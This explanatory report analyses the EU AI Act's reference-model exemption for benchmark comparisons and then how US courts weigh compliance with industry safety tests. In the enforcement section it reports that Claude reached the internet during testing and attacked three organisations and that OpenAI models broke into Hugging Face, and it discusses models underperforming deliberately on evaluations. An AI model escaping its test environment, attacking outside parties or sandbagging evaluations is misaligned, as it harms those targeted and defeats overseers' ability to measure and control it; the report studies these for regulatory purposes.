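- On relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight benchmarks", all its scores are lower than or equal to the reference's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
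- The company knows of no difference between the models that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is higher.

The company must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for missing information and measurement error, both when it compares scores and other characteristics and when it judges how much it knows about the reference.

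If the new model qualifies, the company may skip independent external evaluation of that risk before release and need not give outside evaluators free access to the model to study it afterwards. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the company has identified, the company can also omit the six-monthly Model Report updates that the Code otherwise requires for a company's most capable models, and need not publish a summary of the report. If all the company's models qualify, it need not publish a summary of its overall safety framework.

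The company must still carry out its own evaluations, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It must also send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies its use of the exemption, though the public may not see that justification.

If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the steps it skipped. The new model can stay on sale during that time. The Code gives no similar period for a change in the new model itself, such as access to more powerful tools. If such a change means the model no longer meets the conditions, the exemption should end at once.

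### Comparing two models

Suppose a company wants to release a new model under the exemption for cyber offence. It runs three benchmarks on the new model and on an older one that qualifies as a reference.

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Older model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in code | 400 | 41% | 36% |
| Writing attacks that exploit flaws | 200 | 22% | 21% |
| Questions on network security | 1,000 | 78% | 79% |

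The third result breaks the rule unless one point counts as negligible. The company can fairly argue that it does, because with 1,000 questions, random variation could easily produce a difference of three points in either direction. If two models were equally capable and the tests were independent, the new one would score no higher on all three only about one time in eight, ignoring ties, so some tolerance is sensible. The company also has a reason to run as few benchmarks as it can, because each one is another chance to fail.

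The second result is more worrying, although it appears to satisfy the rule. On 200 tasks, the 95% interval for the difference runs from the new model scoring about nine points lower than the older one to scoring seven points higher, so it might be substantially better at writing attacks. For the company to be 95% confident that it was no better, the new model would have to score about 15.5% or less, instead of 21%. With 2,000 tasks, a score just under 20% would be enough. These figures assume that the two sets of results are independent. If both models attempt the same tasks, a smaller gap will usually be enough when the results are compared task by task.

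The Code does not prescribe 95% confidence or any other figure, so companies can apply very different margins and each call theirs sufficiently wide. But a company that accepted a score of 21% against a threshold of 22% on 200 tasks, with no allowance for chance, would struggle to argue that it had included any safety margin.

The scores are also only one of the conditions for the exemption. If the older model only answers questions and the new one can operate a computer unattended for days, the company should foresee a different kind of attack, one that needs no skilled operator. The exemption would then be unavailable even if the new model scored lower on every benchmark. It could also be unavailable if the company planned to let people download the new model, because they could remove its safeguards. A smaller, cheaper version of the older model, with the same tools and safeguards, would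 be a much better candidate.

### Low scores from weak testing

A model can get a low score because its testers didn't try hard enough to draw out its abilities. In the example, suppose engineers spent a year improving the prompts and tools they used to test the older model, but ran the new one on its default settings. With the same effort, the new model might complete 68 of the 200 attack-writing tasks (34%) and clearly fail the comparison. The company therefore benefits from testing the older model more thoroughly than the new one.

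Appendix 3 of the Code requires companies to use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's capabilities and to reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. Companies must at least match the efforts of the people likely to misuse the model, and reproduce the tools and settings of its expected use. The evaluations must be reproducible and have internal and external validity. The Code also allows "lighter-touch" evaluations during development that need not follow Appendix 3, and a company might confuse these with the exemption's "light-weight" benchmarks. But the Code requires light-weight benchmarks under Measure 3.2, to which Appendix 3 applies, so the better reading is that these benchmarks must meet the stricter rules.

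These rules are good, but the exemption removes the external evaluators, who are best placed to find out whether a company has followed them. With a better prompt, they might find that a model reported to score 21% can actually score 34%. Because a low score helps a company qualify for the exemption, an underestimate can prevent the testing that might correct it.

The AI Office can still catch the problem by reviewing the Model Report, which must describe how the company ran each relevant evaluation and drew out the model's abilities. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and the office can ask for many more. Five samples would be unlikely to expose a carefully hidden weakness, but they might show that a model had been refusing to attempt the tasks. The office also needs enough staff to review the reports. When the chapter was published, its lead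 drafters called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

An inexpensive remedy would be for external evaluators to repeat only the lightweight benchmarks, with equal effort on both models. The comparison would then no longer depend on the company's diligence, and the company would still avoid the cost of a full outside evaluation.

### Old models as references

A model on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full risk assessment under the Code. The company only has to know enough about the model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This is a weak test for a model that few people have examined, since evidence of danger may be missing only because nobody has looked for it.

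The drafters had practical reasons to accept older models. Reassessing them all would have taken scarce staff away from newer, more capable systems, and months of use by millions of people without a known disaster is some evidence about a model's risks. That evidence is better for common harms than for rare catastrophes, because a model could be capable of helping with a biological weapon for a year before anyone with the necessary skill and intent tried to use it.

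AI progress limits the damage if a risk was wrongly accepted in 2025. When the Code came out, its drafters counted OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most advanced models on the EU market. Today's leading models are far more capable, so they should not qualify by comparison with that generation. The older models are now mainly useful as references for releasing smaller or cheaper models, though the wrongly accepted risk could persist in many of these.

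Chains of comparisons could also hide a material change. If each new model scores one point higher than the last and the company dismisses each increase as minor, the total after ten releases is ten points, which could be material. The Code should prevent this, because a model released after the Code was published can become a reference only after completing the full assessment. Appendix 2 also treats the steps that an exempt model skips as missing parts of that assessment. A company might still argue that using a permitted exemption counts as completing the process. The AI Office could settle the matter by requiring every comparison to go back to a fully assessed model.

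### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce the duties on GPAI providers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can therefore test whether a model claimed to be safer scores lower than its reference model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

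The first cases may concern security incidents rather than benchmark scores. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. Neither company has been found to have broken the Act over these incidents.

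The main legal dispute is whether the Act applies at all. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest its reach. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model's release, and the incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, a definition that poorly fits an agent that escapes from a laboratory or simulation.

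## How United States courts treat compliance with industry tests

In an American injury case, passing an industry test usually helps a product's maker but is seldom enough to win. Courts developed these rules in disputes over tugboats, pyjamas, scaffolding and pickup trucks, and an AI developer with a good benchmark score will have to argue from those cases.

### Industry practice and reasonable care

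In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for the loss of two coal barges that sank in a storm off New Jersey in March 1928. The tugs towing the barges had no working radios, so their crews missed weather reports that would have warned them. The owners could argue that this was not unusual, because only some tugs carried radios at the time. Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that some precautions are so important that an entire industry's neglect of them is no excuse.

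Hurwitz and Lu treat this case as the usual starting point for how negligence law deals with standards. A jury can take a defendant's compliance with industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, because other companies facing the same problem reached the same answer. The jury can also decide that all of them were careless. Suppose that every chatbot developer tests for self-harm risks with single messages, and that testing whole conversations would cost little more. A developer could cite the common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but an injured user could use Hand's reasoning to argue that the whole industry was careless.

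The weight courts give a common practice should depend on how the industry arrived at it. Hurwitz and Lu argue that custom deserves respect largely because it reflects accumulated experience, and that a new field such as AI has had little time to accumulate any. Their argument seems right for a benchmark that became popular because it was convenient, but it is less persuasive for a test that developers built from records of real injuries, even if the test is only a year old.

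If the law requires a test, failing to carry it out can count as negligence in itself, which lawyers call negligence per se. This normally applies only where the legislature meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm they suffered. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), which Hurwitz and Lu discuss, New York's highest court would not let a jury infer negligence solely from the fact that the person who injured a patient was practising medicine without a licence. By the same logic, skipping a compulsory test for political bias would not alone make a developer liable for a poisoning. A developer that passes every compulsory test may still be negligent, just as a driver who keeps to the speed limit on an icy road may be.

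### Section 4 of the Third Restatement

Product liability law has a similar rule, set out in section 4 of the Third Restatement on product liability (1998), which applies to claims about defective designs and inadequate warnings. Under section 4, a product that breaks an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. If the product complies, the jury should take that into account but may still find it defective. Restatements are published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, to summarise American law and sometimes recommend changes to it. A restatement binds nobody until a court adopts it.

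This difference makes sense if the rule is a minimum. Suppose a regulation required chatbots to refuse at least 95% of requests for help with poisoning someone. A chatbot that refused 93% would be defective as to that risk. An injured person would not have to prove that its design was unreasonable, but would still have to prove that the defect caused the injury. The invented chatbot from earlier sections, which refused 97%, would comply. Its developer could present that compliance to the jury, but an injured person could still argue that 97% was too low for a product with millions of users. Neither score would settle a claim that the chatbot had encouraged a suicide, because that is a different risk.

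Section 4 covers only statutes and regulations. AILuminate and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary, so a developer could not rely on the section for either of them unless a legislature or regulator adopted it. Most states let juries hear about voluntary standards anyway, as ordinary evidence. (Some legislatures give compliant products a presumption in their favour, and federal law occasionally pre-empts the claim altogether.)

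### The survey of 107 cases

To find out how courts apply these principles, Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a legal database. They looked for decisions in which phrases such as "industry standard" appeared near words such as "liability", and for decisions that mentioned standards bodies alongside arguments about safer designs. They reviewed the results by hand and kept 107 cases that discussed industry standards in a relevant way.

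They found that compliance was almost never conclusive, and that failing to comply was rarely enough on its own to make a defendant liable. Courts asked what a party was using the standard to prove and whether it applied to that defendant and that risk. The parties often argued over whether the jury should hear about the standard at all, since jurors can mistake an official-looking document for the law.

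The survey cannot show how often compliance wins cases, because it includes only reported decisions and most disputes end without one. If a claimant dropped a case after learning that a helmet had passed the federal test, the case would probably not be in the sample. The search terms also favour cases in which the parties argued over a standard. Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge that the sample is not comprehensive and does not support categorical conclusions, although their abstract calls the courts' resistance to treating standards as decisive "consistent".

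ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the survey. Hurwitz gave it case summaries and detailed outlines, asked it to look for further patterns and write the text, and then revised the result. The article prints some of the prompts, including one in which Hurwitz told ChatGPT that at least one citation was wrong and asked it to find an example. This way of drafting is a reason to check the article's account of a case against the court's opinion. In three of the leading cases, the two differ in ways that matter to a lawyer, though none of the differences undermines the main conclusion.

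### Pyjamas that passed a federal test

On 8 December 1969, four-year-old Lee Ann Gryc was burned when her pyjamas caught fire, although their fabric had passed the flammability test that federal law required for clothing. She had climbed onto a chair to turn off a timer above her family's electric stove, and her pyjama top touched a hot burner. It burned for perhaps 8 to 12 seconds before her mother put it out with a towel. Gryc had second- and third-degree burns and permanent scars on 20% of her body. Riegel Textile Corporation had made the fabric, a soft brushed cotton called flannelette, and sold it without flame-retardant treatment.

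The Minnesota Supreme Court described the test in *Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson Corp* (1980). A tester dried a two-by-six-inch strip of fabric, mounted it in a box at a 45-degree angle and applied a small flame for one second. A brushed fabric passed if it didn't catch fire in that second or took more than four seconds to burn five inches. Riegel's flannelette did not catch fire. When testers forced it to ignite, it took an average of 1.8 seconds to ignite and 9.8 seconds to burn.

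Lee Ann's lawyers attacked the test itself, which newspaper passed with a 48% margin of safety. An expert witness, Robert Johnson, put a copy of the pyjamas on a mannequin of Lee Ann's size and filmed the hem touching a similar burner. The fabric ignited instantly, and the front burned from hem to neck in four to five seconds. Pyjamas made of newsprint burned only slightly faster. Another pair, treated with a flame retardant that was available in 1967, charred after 30 seconds against the heat but did not burst into flames. The official result was accurate for a strip of cloth in a box, but it was a very poor guide to how a loose garment would burn on a child.

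The test's history also counted against Riegel. Congress had adopted it in 1953 mainly to keep a few exceptionally flammable products, such as "torch sweaters" and some children's cowboy chaps, off the market. In 1967 a Senate subcommittee noted that the test had done this but had not reduced deaths and injuries from clothing fires. The textile industry had devised the test, and in 1960 a Riegel vice-president credited a textile association with guiding the government towards its regulations.

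Riegel's experts testified that flannelette burned the way cotton always had, and that the available chemicals would have weakened the fabric, made it less soft and raised its price. The Grycs' own witnesses admitted that no mill was selling treated flannelette in any volume in 1967, but said that mills could have done so as early as 1962. The Grycs also showed that English law had required flame-retardant treatment for similar sleepwear since the 1950s. A jury could conclude that the whole industry had lagged, as with the tugboat radios.

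Riegel's own documents made its position much worse. In 1956 a senior official wrote that the company was "always sitting on somewhat of a powder keg" because its flannelette was so flammable. The head of research knew that newspaper and 19 other samples of paper had passed the federal test, and told a top official. In April 1968, some months after Riegel made the fabric in Lee Ann's pyjamas, another official wrote that runs with treated flannelette had gone well, but that the company would not use the treatments until federal law required it, because of the cost. From 1967 to 1969 Riegel spent $140,000 on flame-retardant research, less than 8% of its research budget.

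The jury awarded Lee Ann $750,000 in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages, and the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld both. The court accepted that passing the test might be relevant to punitive damages but held that it did not rule them out. Courts elsewhere had already decided that passing the same test did not prevent people with burns from recovering compensation.

An AI developer could end up in a similar position. Suppose its engineers discover that a chatbot they all consider dangerous scores 98% on a popular safety benchmark, and the company keeps advertising its own product's 97% score. The engineers' emails about the discovery would give an injured user evidence that the benchmark was weak and that the company knew it.

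### A helmet test that both sides accepted

The cyclist in *Covell v. Bell Sports* (2011) was wearing a Giro Monza helmet that met a US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) standard. According to the CPSC's *Bicycle Helmets*, the standard sets performance requirements for protecting riders' heads in falls and crashes, and a helmet that fails any of them violates federal law. After the manufacturer's expert relied on the standard, the Covells called an expert to respond. The Third Circuit's *David Covell v. Bell Sports Inc* records that experts for both sides agreed the standard was the starting point for any helmet design and that this helmet met it in every respect.

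The trial judge told the jurors they could consider the standard, along with industry customs, in deciding whether the helmet was defective. They decided it wasn't. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved the evidence and the instructions.

Riegel's fabric and Bell's helmet had both passed compulsory federal tests. The fabric test was aimed mostly at other products, and Lee Ann's lawyers showed the jury newsprint pyjamas in flames. The helmet test addressed cyclists' head injuries, and the Covells' own expert accepted it as a sensible starting point. Even so, passing it did not guarantee that Bell would win, because the jurors could still find that a helmet meeting the federal minimum was not good enough.

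*Covell* is a poor guide to Pennsylvania law today. The federal judges had to apply that state's law, and they stood by an earlier prediction that Pennsylvania's highest court would adopt the Third Restatement, according to Tort Talk's *Important Products Liability Decision from Third Circuit Court of Appeals* (2011). That court refused to adopt it in *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014). Hurwitz and Lu list *Covell* among cases from other jurisdictions, which hides its conflict with the Pennsylvania decisions they discuss just before it.

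### Pennsylvania's exclusion of compliance evidence

Michael Sullivan fell through a six-foot mobile scaffold at a building site when its platform collapsed. Two spring-loaded pins held the platform in place once the user turned them to cover its edge. Sullivan argued that the design was defective because a worker could accidentally turn the pins off the platform during normal use. The manufacturer, Werner, had an expert ready to testify that the scaffold met the rules of the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, and the standards of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

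In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (Mundy, 2023), the trial judge excluded evidence of compliance with industry standards. When the jurors later asked to inspect a scaffold, a defence lawyer first had to cover its OSHA and ANSI certification stickers. The jury awarded Sullivan $2.5 million.

In December 2023 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the exclusion. Justice Mundy, writing for three of the six justices, began with the principle that a seller is strictly liable for a defective product even if it took all possible care. She reasoned that a scaffold's compliance with a standard shows that the manufacturer was careful, or that an agency or committee would approve of the scaffold, but doesn't help the jury understand how the pins behave. A whole industry can also share the same bad design. If the product complies because of a real safety feature, the manufacturer can presumably show the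 jury that feature. Werner could therefore have offered measurements of the force needed to turn a pin, as long as it didn't add that they met the ANSI standard.

This rule makes practical sense because jurors may be impressed by a certificate when they cannot judge the standard behind it. During deliberations, the jurors in *Sullivan* asked whether OSHA inspects every product on the market, which suggests they might have taken the stickers as proof of a government inspection. A court that applied the same rule to a chatbot might let the developer show that the chatbot refused 291 of 300 requests for help with harming someone, but not that MLCommons graded the result "Very Good". This distinction would be hard to apply, because the 300 prompts are themselves part of a test that someone designed.

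The argument is weaker where Mundy treats ANSI standards as rules about a manufacturer's conduct. Some are, but others set measurable requirements for the product, such as the minimum width of a ladder's rungs, and meeting one of those proves something about the ladder itself. The reasoning applies much better to a management certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001 than to a performance test.

Chief Justice Todd (2023), dissenting in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, argued that a design and the designer's choices are largely inseparable. The jury had to weigh the scaffold's risks against the burden of making it safer, and a standard that many manufacturers follow can help show what was technically feasible and at what cost. Todd thought jurors could handle this evidence with the usual help from cross-examination and the judge's instructions. He took their question about OSHA as a sign that excluding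 the standards had confused them.

Todd also objected that Pennsylvania lets claimants prove that a product broke a standard but doesn't let manufacturers prove that theirs met one. Unequal treatment can be fair, because failing to meet a minimum is more informative than meeting it. Section 4 of the Third Restatement gives the two different weight for that reason, but it lets the jury hear about both, which seems better for a test that measures the product.

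Few states share Pennsylvania's rule. Todd cited a count by the Product Liability Advisory Council, which had filed a brief in the case. It found that 44 states admit evidence of compliance with government safety standards and 46 admit it for voluntary ones. Only Montana took the same position as Pennsylvania. Sullivan's lawyers counted 14 other states whose highest courts allowed such evidence, and only under certain circumstances.

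The rule may not last even in Pennsylvania. Justice Mundy's lead opinion did not have a majority, although Hurwitz and Lu present the rule as the court's holding. One seat was vacant, two justices dissented, and Justice Donohue agreed only with the result. The law firm Spilman points out that the lead opinion may therefore not bind later courts. Trial judges in the state still have authority for excluding evidence of compliance, because the intermediate Superior Court had already done so in a unanimous published decision. The lead opinion also covers only cases in which jurors weigh a design's risks against its benefits. It leaves open whether the rule applies when jurors instead judge a product by what an ordinary consumer would expect.

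Claimants can affect whether the jury sees evidence of compliance by choosing which claims to pursue. Sullivan originally sued for negligence as well, but dropped that claim at trial. If he had kept it, Werner could have offered the standards as evidence of reasonable care. A person injured by a chatbot in Pennsylvania might likewise give up a plausible negligence claim to keep the developer's test certificates from the jury.

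### California's limited purposes

In April 2010, William Kim lost control of a 2005 Toyota Tundra pickup on a wet mountain road and went over the edge. The injuries left him quadriplegic. Vehicle stability control, which brakes individual wheels to help the driver stay on course, was only an option on that model. Kim and his wife argued that it should have been standard, and their expert put the cost at about $300 to $350 a vehicle. Toyota's product planning manager testified that no competitor offered it on 2005 pickups, even as an option. The jury found that the truck's design was not defective.

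In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corporation* (2018), the California Supreme Court upheld that verdict and explained how evidence about competitors could be used. Toyota could use it to help the jury decide whether the truck was as safe as it should have been, given the feasibility and cost of alternatives. Toyota could not use it to argue that it had acted reasonably and was therefore not liable, because a truck can have the same safety features as every other truck and still be defective. The lower appeals court had reasoned that an industry's custom may reflect independent research and practical experience of balancing safety, cost and function. Without evidence of that custom, a jury would have less information for weighing them.

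The Kims used the same witness for their own case. The manager admitted that Toyota already fitted stability control as standard on some of its SUVs, and that one of its engineers had recommended doing the same for the Tundra. The Kims argued that Toyota had left it out because it saw no competitive advantage in including it. A whole industry may lack a safety feature because the feature is impractical or because the companies had no commercial reason to offer it, and jurors can choose between these explanations only if they hear the evidence.

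Hurwitz and Lu describe the decision correctly in their main text, but one of their footnotes misdescribes it as a case about failing to comply with stability-control standards. The dispute was about industry custom, meaning what companies actually do. The California Supreme Court distinguished custom from the state of the art, meaning what companies could do with the available technology. For chatbots, a table of rivals' safety scores is evidence of custom, while an experiment in which a developer halves the number of harmful responses by adding a filter is evidence of what that developer could have done.

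An earlier California appeal is closer to a dispute over AI benchmark scores. In *Howard v. Omni Hotels* (2012), a guest slipped in a hotel bathtub, and the manufacturer showed that the tub's non-slip coating met technical standards set by trade associations. According to the California Supreme Court, the appeals court treated compliance with those standards as a proper factor in weighing the design, but not as a complete defence.

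California also has a reason to admit such evidence that does not apply in Pennsylvania. Once a claimant in California shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. It would be harsh to require this proof while excluding evidence about which alternatives were practical.

The weakness of California's approach is that jurors may confuse the permitted use of the evidence with the forbidden one. "None of our competitors did this" sounds like an excuse whatever purpose the lawyer gives for it. The trial judge had invited the Kims to draft an instruction limiting how jurors could use the evidence, then rejected their wording and gave no such instruction. A concurring opinion called this an error, but the majority did not decide the point because it fell outside the question the court had agreed to hear.

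California's rule is more secure than Pennsylvania's. Five justices joined the majority, according to *Supreme Court allows limited defense use of custom-and-practice evidence in products liability* (2018), a post by Horvitz & Levy, a law firm that had filed a brief in the case.

### Compliance and punitive damages

Compensatory damages cover a claimant's losses, while punitive damages punish the defendant and discourage similar conduct. Punitive damages therefore depend on what the defendant knew and intended. A company that honestly relied on a respected test may have sold a dangerous product without realising it. Strict liability will still require it to compensate the people it injured, but a jury has little reason to punish it.

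Hurwitz and Lu report that courts generally reject punitive damages when the defendant complied with standards, but they cite only three cases. By their account, a federal judge in *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* (2015) ruled out punitive damages before trial because the forklift met ANSI and OSHA standards. In *Drabik v. Stanley-Bostitch* (1993), a federal appeals court counted compliance as one factor against letting the jury consider punitive damages. *Lopez v. Three Rivers* (2000) gives weaker support because the defendant had not shown that it complied with an industry standard. The evidence of such a standard was unclear, and the defendant had instead taken legal advice that no statute required certain markings.

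Riegel made the same argument in *Gryc*, claiming that a company complying with federal law could not have the guilty state of mind that punitive damages require. The Minnesota Supreme Court rejected this because Riegel knew the test could not identify dangerous flannelette, and so had not relied on it in good faith. The trial judge had told the jury to consider the extent of federal safety regulation, but also the size of the danger, the cost of reducing it and how much the manufacturer knew.

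Punitive damages are now harder to win in Minnesota. The jurors in *Gryc* only had to find it more likely than not that Riegel had acted in reckless disregard of others. The Minnesota Legislature's *2005 Minnesota Statutes* (2005) requires clear and convincing evidence of deliberate disregard. The defendant must have known of facts that created a high probability of injury, or intentionally disregarded them, and gone ahead anyway. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *549.20 Minnesota Statutes 2017* (2017) also provides for a separate proceeding on whether to award punitive damages and how much, and requires the court to review any award. The "powder keg" memorandum might satisfy even this stricter test. A developer with a good benchmark score and no such memorandum would be much safer from punitive damages, but not from compensatory damages.

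Pennsylvania's exclusion might not apply to punitive damages. The lead opinion in *Sullivan* bars compliance evidence offered to show that a product is not defective. A manufacturer accused of conscious wrongdoing could argue that it was offering the same evidence to rebut that accusation, and a judge could let jurors hear it only after they had decided whether the product was defective.

### What gives a test weight

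A court weighing a test result should first ask who wrote the test and who ran it. Justice Donohue (2023), concurring in *Sullivan, M., et ux. v. Werner Co., Aplts*, voted to exclude Werner's evidence because the company had not answered such questions. It had not even given the trial judge a copy of the standards. Donohue wanted to know what their writers had considered, whether Werner or an outsider had certified the scaffold, and whether the standards merely recorded what manufacturers already did.

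Donohue described a federal case about ANSI's ladder standard, *Little Giant v. Tricam* (2022). An association of ladder manufacturers and suppliers funded the standard. The standard's committee included manufacturers, users and others such as insurers, and no group could hold more than a third of the seats. But manufacturers tested their own ladders on an honour system, and the standard was based on existing designs. The judge concluded that the committee had not meant the rule on rung width to exclude a type of ladder that manufacturers represented on it were already making.

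A test can still have value when industry was involved in it, because manufacturers often know things about their products that outsiders don't. But the other side can ask about that involvement in cross-examination. If a chatbot's developer wrote a test's 300 prompts, chose the grader and announced the score, the developer will have to defend each of those decisions.

A defendant may also have to justify its choice of test. In *Anderson v. Hedstrom* (1999), Hurwitz and Lu report, two standards bodies took different approaches to product warnings, and a federal court left for trial the question of whether the defendant had picked the better benchmark. AI developers can choose from more than 200 safety benchmarks, so they can expect their choices to be challenged often.

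The test must also cover the risk that caused the injury. Riegel's test was weak evidence partly because Congress had adopted it with other products in mind. Hurwitz and Lu describe a similar problem with OSHA rules, which some courts have refused to consider in claims against manufacturers because they govern employers. A judge might likewise exclude the 97% score as a distraction in a trial about a teenager's suicide. (Expert witnesses will usually argue over how closely a test matches the injury.)

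Jurors also need to know whether a pass mark was a target or a minimum. The helmet rule in *Covell* set "minimum performance criteria", and a product can meet a minimum while lacking a cheap improvement that would have prevented the injury. Riegel's untreated flannelette passed the federal test comfortably but burst into flames where treated flannelette charred, so passing did little to show that leaving out the treatment was acceptable. A benchmark on which nearly every chatbot scores above 95% has the same limitation. A chatbot's developer would have better evidence if it tested the chatbot with and without each safeguard it considered, and could explain to a jury why it left any out.

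## Statutes that protect products which meet a standard

Unless a statute sets a different rule, a jury weighs a passed test along with the other evidence. A legislature can instead give compliance a fixed legal effect, from a presumption in the manufacturer's favor to a complete defense. The table lists the main forms of protection from weakest to strongest.

| Protection | What the defendant has to prove | What the claimant can still argue |
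|---|---|---|
| Rebuttable presumption | The product met the standard, and the standard covered the risk | That the standard was inadequate, or any other ground the statute allows; the claimant has to prove it |
| Affirmative defence | Every condition in the statute, such as a current safety certificate | That the defendant missed a condition, or that an exception applies |
| Conclusive presumption | The product had the required approval and complied with it | Only the exceptions in the statute; proof that the product was dangerous makes no difference |
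| Pre-emption | Federal law displaces the claim | That federal law leaves room for the claim, for instance because the defendant broke the federal rule itself |

The order is only approximate, because a rebuttable presumption may protect a manufacturer almost as well as a conclusive one if claimants can rarely get the evidence to rebut it.

### The Texas presumption

Since 2003, Texas has presumed that a manufacturer is not liable for its product's design if the design complied with mandatory federal safety standards. The standards must have applied when the company made the product, and must have "governed the product risk" that allegedly caused the injury. The injured person can rebut the presumption by proving that the standards were inadequate to protect the public from unreasonable risks, or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government or misrepresented it.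 In *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*, decided in June 2024, the Supreme Court of Texas listed ten other states with similar presumptions.

For a time, juries seemed able to set aside the Texas presumption fairly easily. In *Toyota v. Reavis*, a rear-end collision threw the parents in a family's 2002 Lexus into the back seat, where they struck their two children and caused skull fractures and brain injuries. The jury awarded $242 million, although the Lexus met all applicable safety standards, according to Dallas Appellate Blog's *Dallas Court Affirms 9-Figure Judgment Against Toyota* (2021). The trial judge reduced the award to $213 million. The Texas Lawbook reported that the Dallas Court of Appeals upheld most of the judgment in June 2021 but cleared Toyota's American sales subsidiary.

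*Reavis* is no longer good authority. The parties jointly asked to end the case, and the Supreme Court of Texas vacated both the appeal judgment and the trial judgment without considering the merits (*Orders Pronounced January 7, 2022*, 2022).

The court did consider the presumption in *Milburn*. In 2015 Sarah Milburn was riding in the middle of the third row of a 2011 Honda Odyssey when a pickup truck hit it. Her seat belt hung from the ceiling, and its lower end clipped to an anchor beside the seat. The anchor was loose, so when she buckled the belt, nothing held her lap. The crash left her quadriplegic. Her lawyers asked 53 people to put on the same belt with the anchor loose, and 50 did it wrong. The jury found that the federal standard allowing this design was inadequate, and the trial court ordered Honda to pay just under $26 million.

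The Supreme Court of Texas reversed the judgment by seven votes to two, and Milburn got nothing from Honda. The majority reasoned that a claimant in any design case must already prove the design unreasonably dangerous, so the presumption would have no effect if the same proof rebutted it. The claimant therefore needs separate evidence that the standard was inadequate. She might show that the regulator overlooked a risk, considered only cost, or weighed the evidence badly, or that new data had made the standard out of date by the time the company built the product. Milburn's usability expert had not read the standards. The federal road safety agency had discussed the misuse of detachable belts in 2004, before deciding to allow them in folding seats.

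In a dissent reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Devine objected that the majority had in effect made a rebuttable presumption conclusive, and had refused Milburn a new trial in which to meet its requirements. The majority was right that the presumption must have some effect, but it gave little weight to the 53-person experiment. The regulator knew that some people would misuse these belts, but the opinion cites no official estimate of how many. If nearly everyone uses a belt incorrectly, that is evidence about the standard as well as the van.

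An AI developer could not use this presumption today for a good AILuminate grade, because AILuminate is not a federal standard. If Congress made a benchmark compulsory, the developer would still have to show that the benchmark governed the risk in question. In *Kia Motors v. Ruiz* (2014), which the court discusses in *Milburn*, an airbag failed to inflate. The federal crash test measured how well airbags protect people once they inflate, not how often they fail to inflate, so Kia did not get the presumption. Similarly, a refusal test that a chatbot passed with its safety filter on would not govern the risk that the filter stops working.

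### Michigan's drug immunity

Michigan went further in 1995 by protecting a drug's maker from product liability claims if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug, and the drug and its label complied with the approval. The Michigan Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003), a case about diet drugs. It rejected the claimants' argument that the legislature had unconstitutionally handed its power to a federal agency, because the FDA made its decisions for its own purposes and Michigan only attached a consequence to them. Broaddus (2023) records that the court called the protection "an absolute defense". Patients tried to avoid the law by suing in other states, without success.

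According to the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate*, the immunity did not cover drugs sold after the FDA had withdrawn them, or companies that had bribed FDA officials or intentionally withheld information that would have changed the FDA's decision. But in *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst* (2004), a federal appeals court held that patients could use the exceptions for fraud and bribery only if the federal government had found the wrongdoing, which would make those exceptions of little use to patients until the government acted. Another appeals court disagreed, and in 2008 the US Supreme Court split four to four and left the question open.

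The immunity also affected claims that were not about injuries. In 2011 Michigan's attorney general tried to recover public money spent on the painkiller Vioxx, alleging that its maker, Merck, had misrepresented the drug's safety. The immunity thwarted the suit, according to the Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency (2023).

Michigan repealed the immunity effective 13 February 2024. Faegre Drinker's *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity Provision* describes the immunity as the only one of its kind in the country and says the repeal probably applies only to later injuries. Michigan still presumes non-liability, but an injured patient can try to rebut that presumption.

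### When federal law displaces injury claims

Whether pre-emption blocks an injury claim depends heavily on what the federal government decided about the product, as four US Supreme Court cases show.

Alexis Geier was driving a 1987 Honda Accord with seat belts but no airbag when she hit a tree. She and her parents sued Honda for not fitting an airbag. Federal rules at the time required carmakers to install airbags or other automatic restraints in only some of their new cars, starting with 10%. The Department of Transportation wanted to introduce a mix of devices gradually, partly to compare them and partly so that drivers would accept them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a state-law duty to fit airbags would obstruct this plan, so federal law barred the claim.

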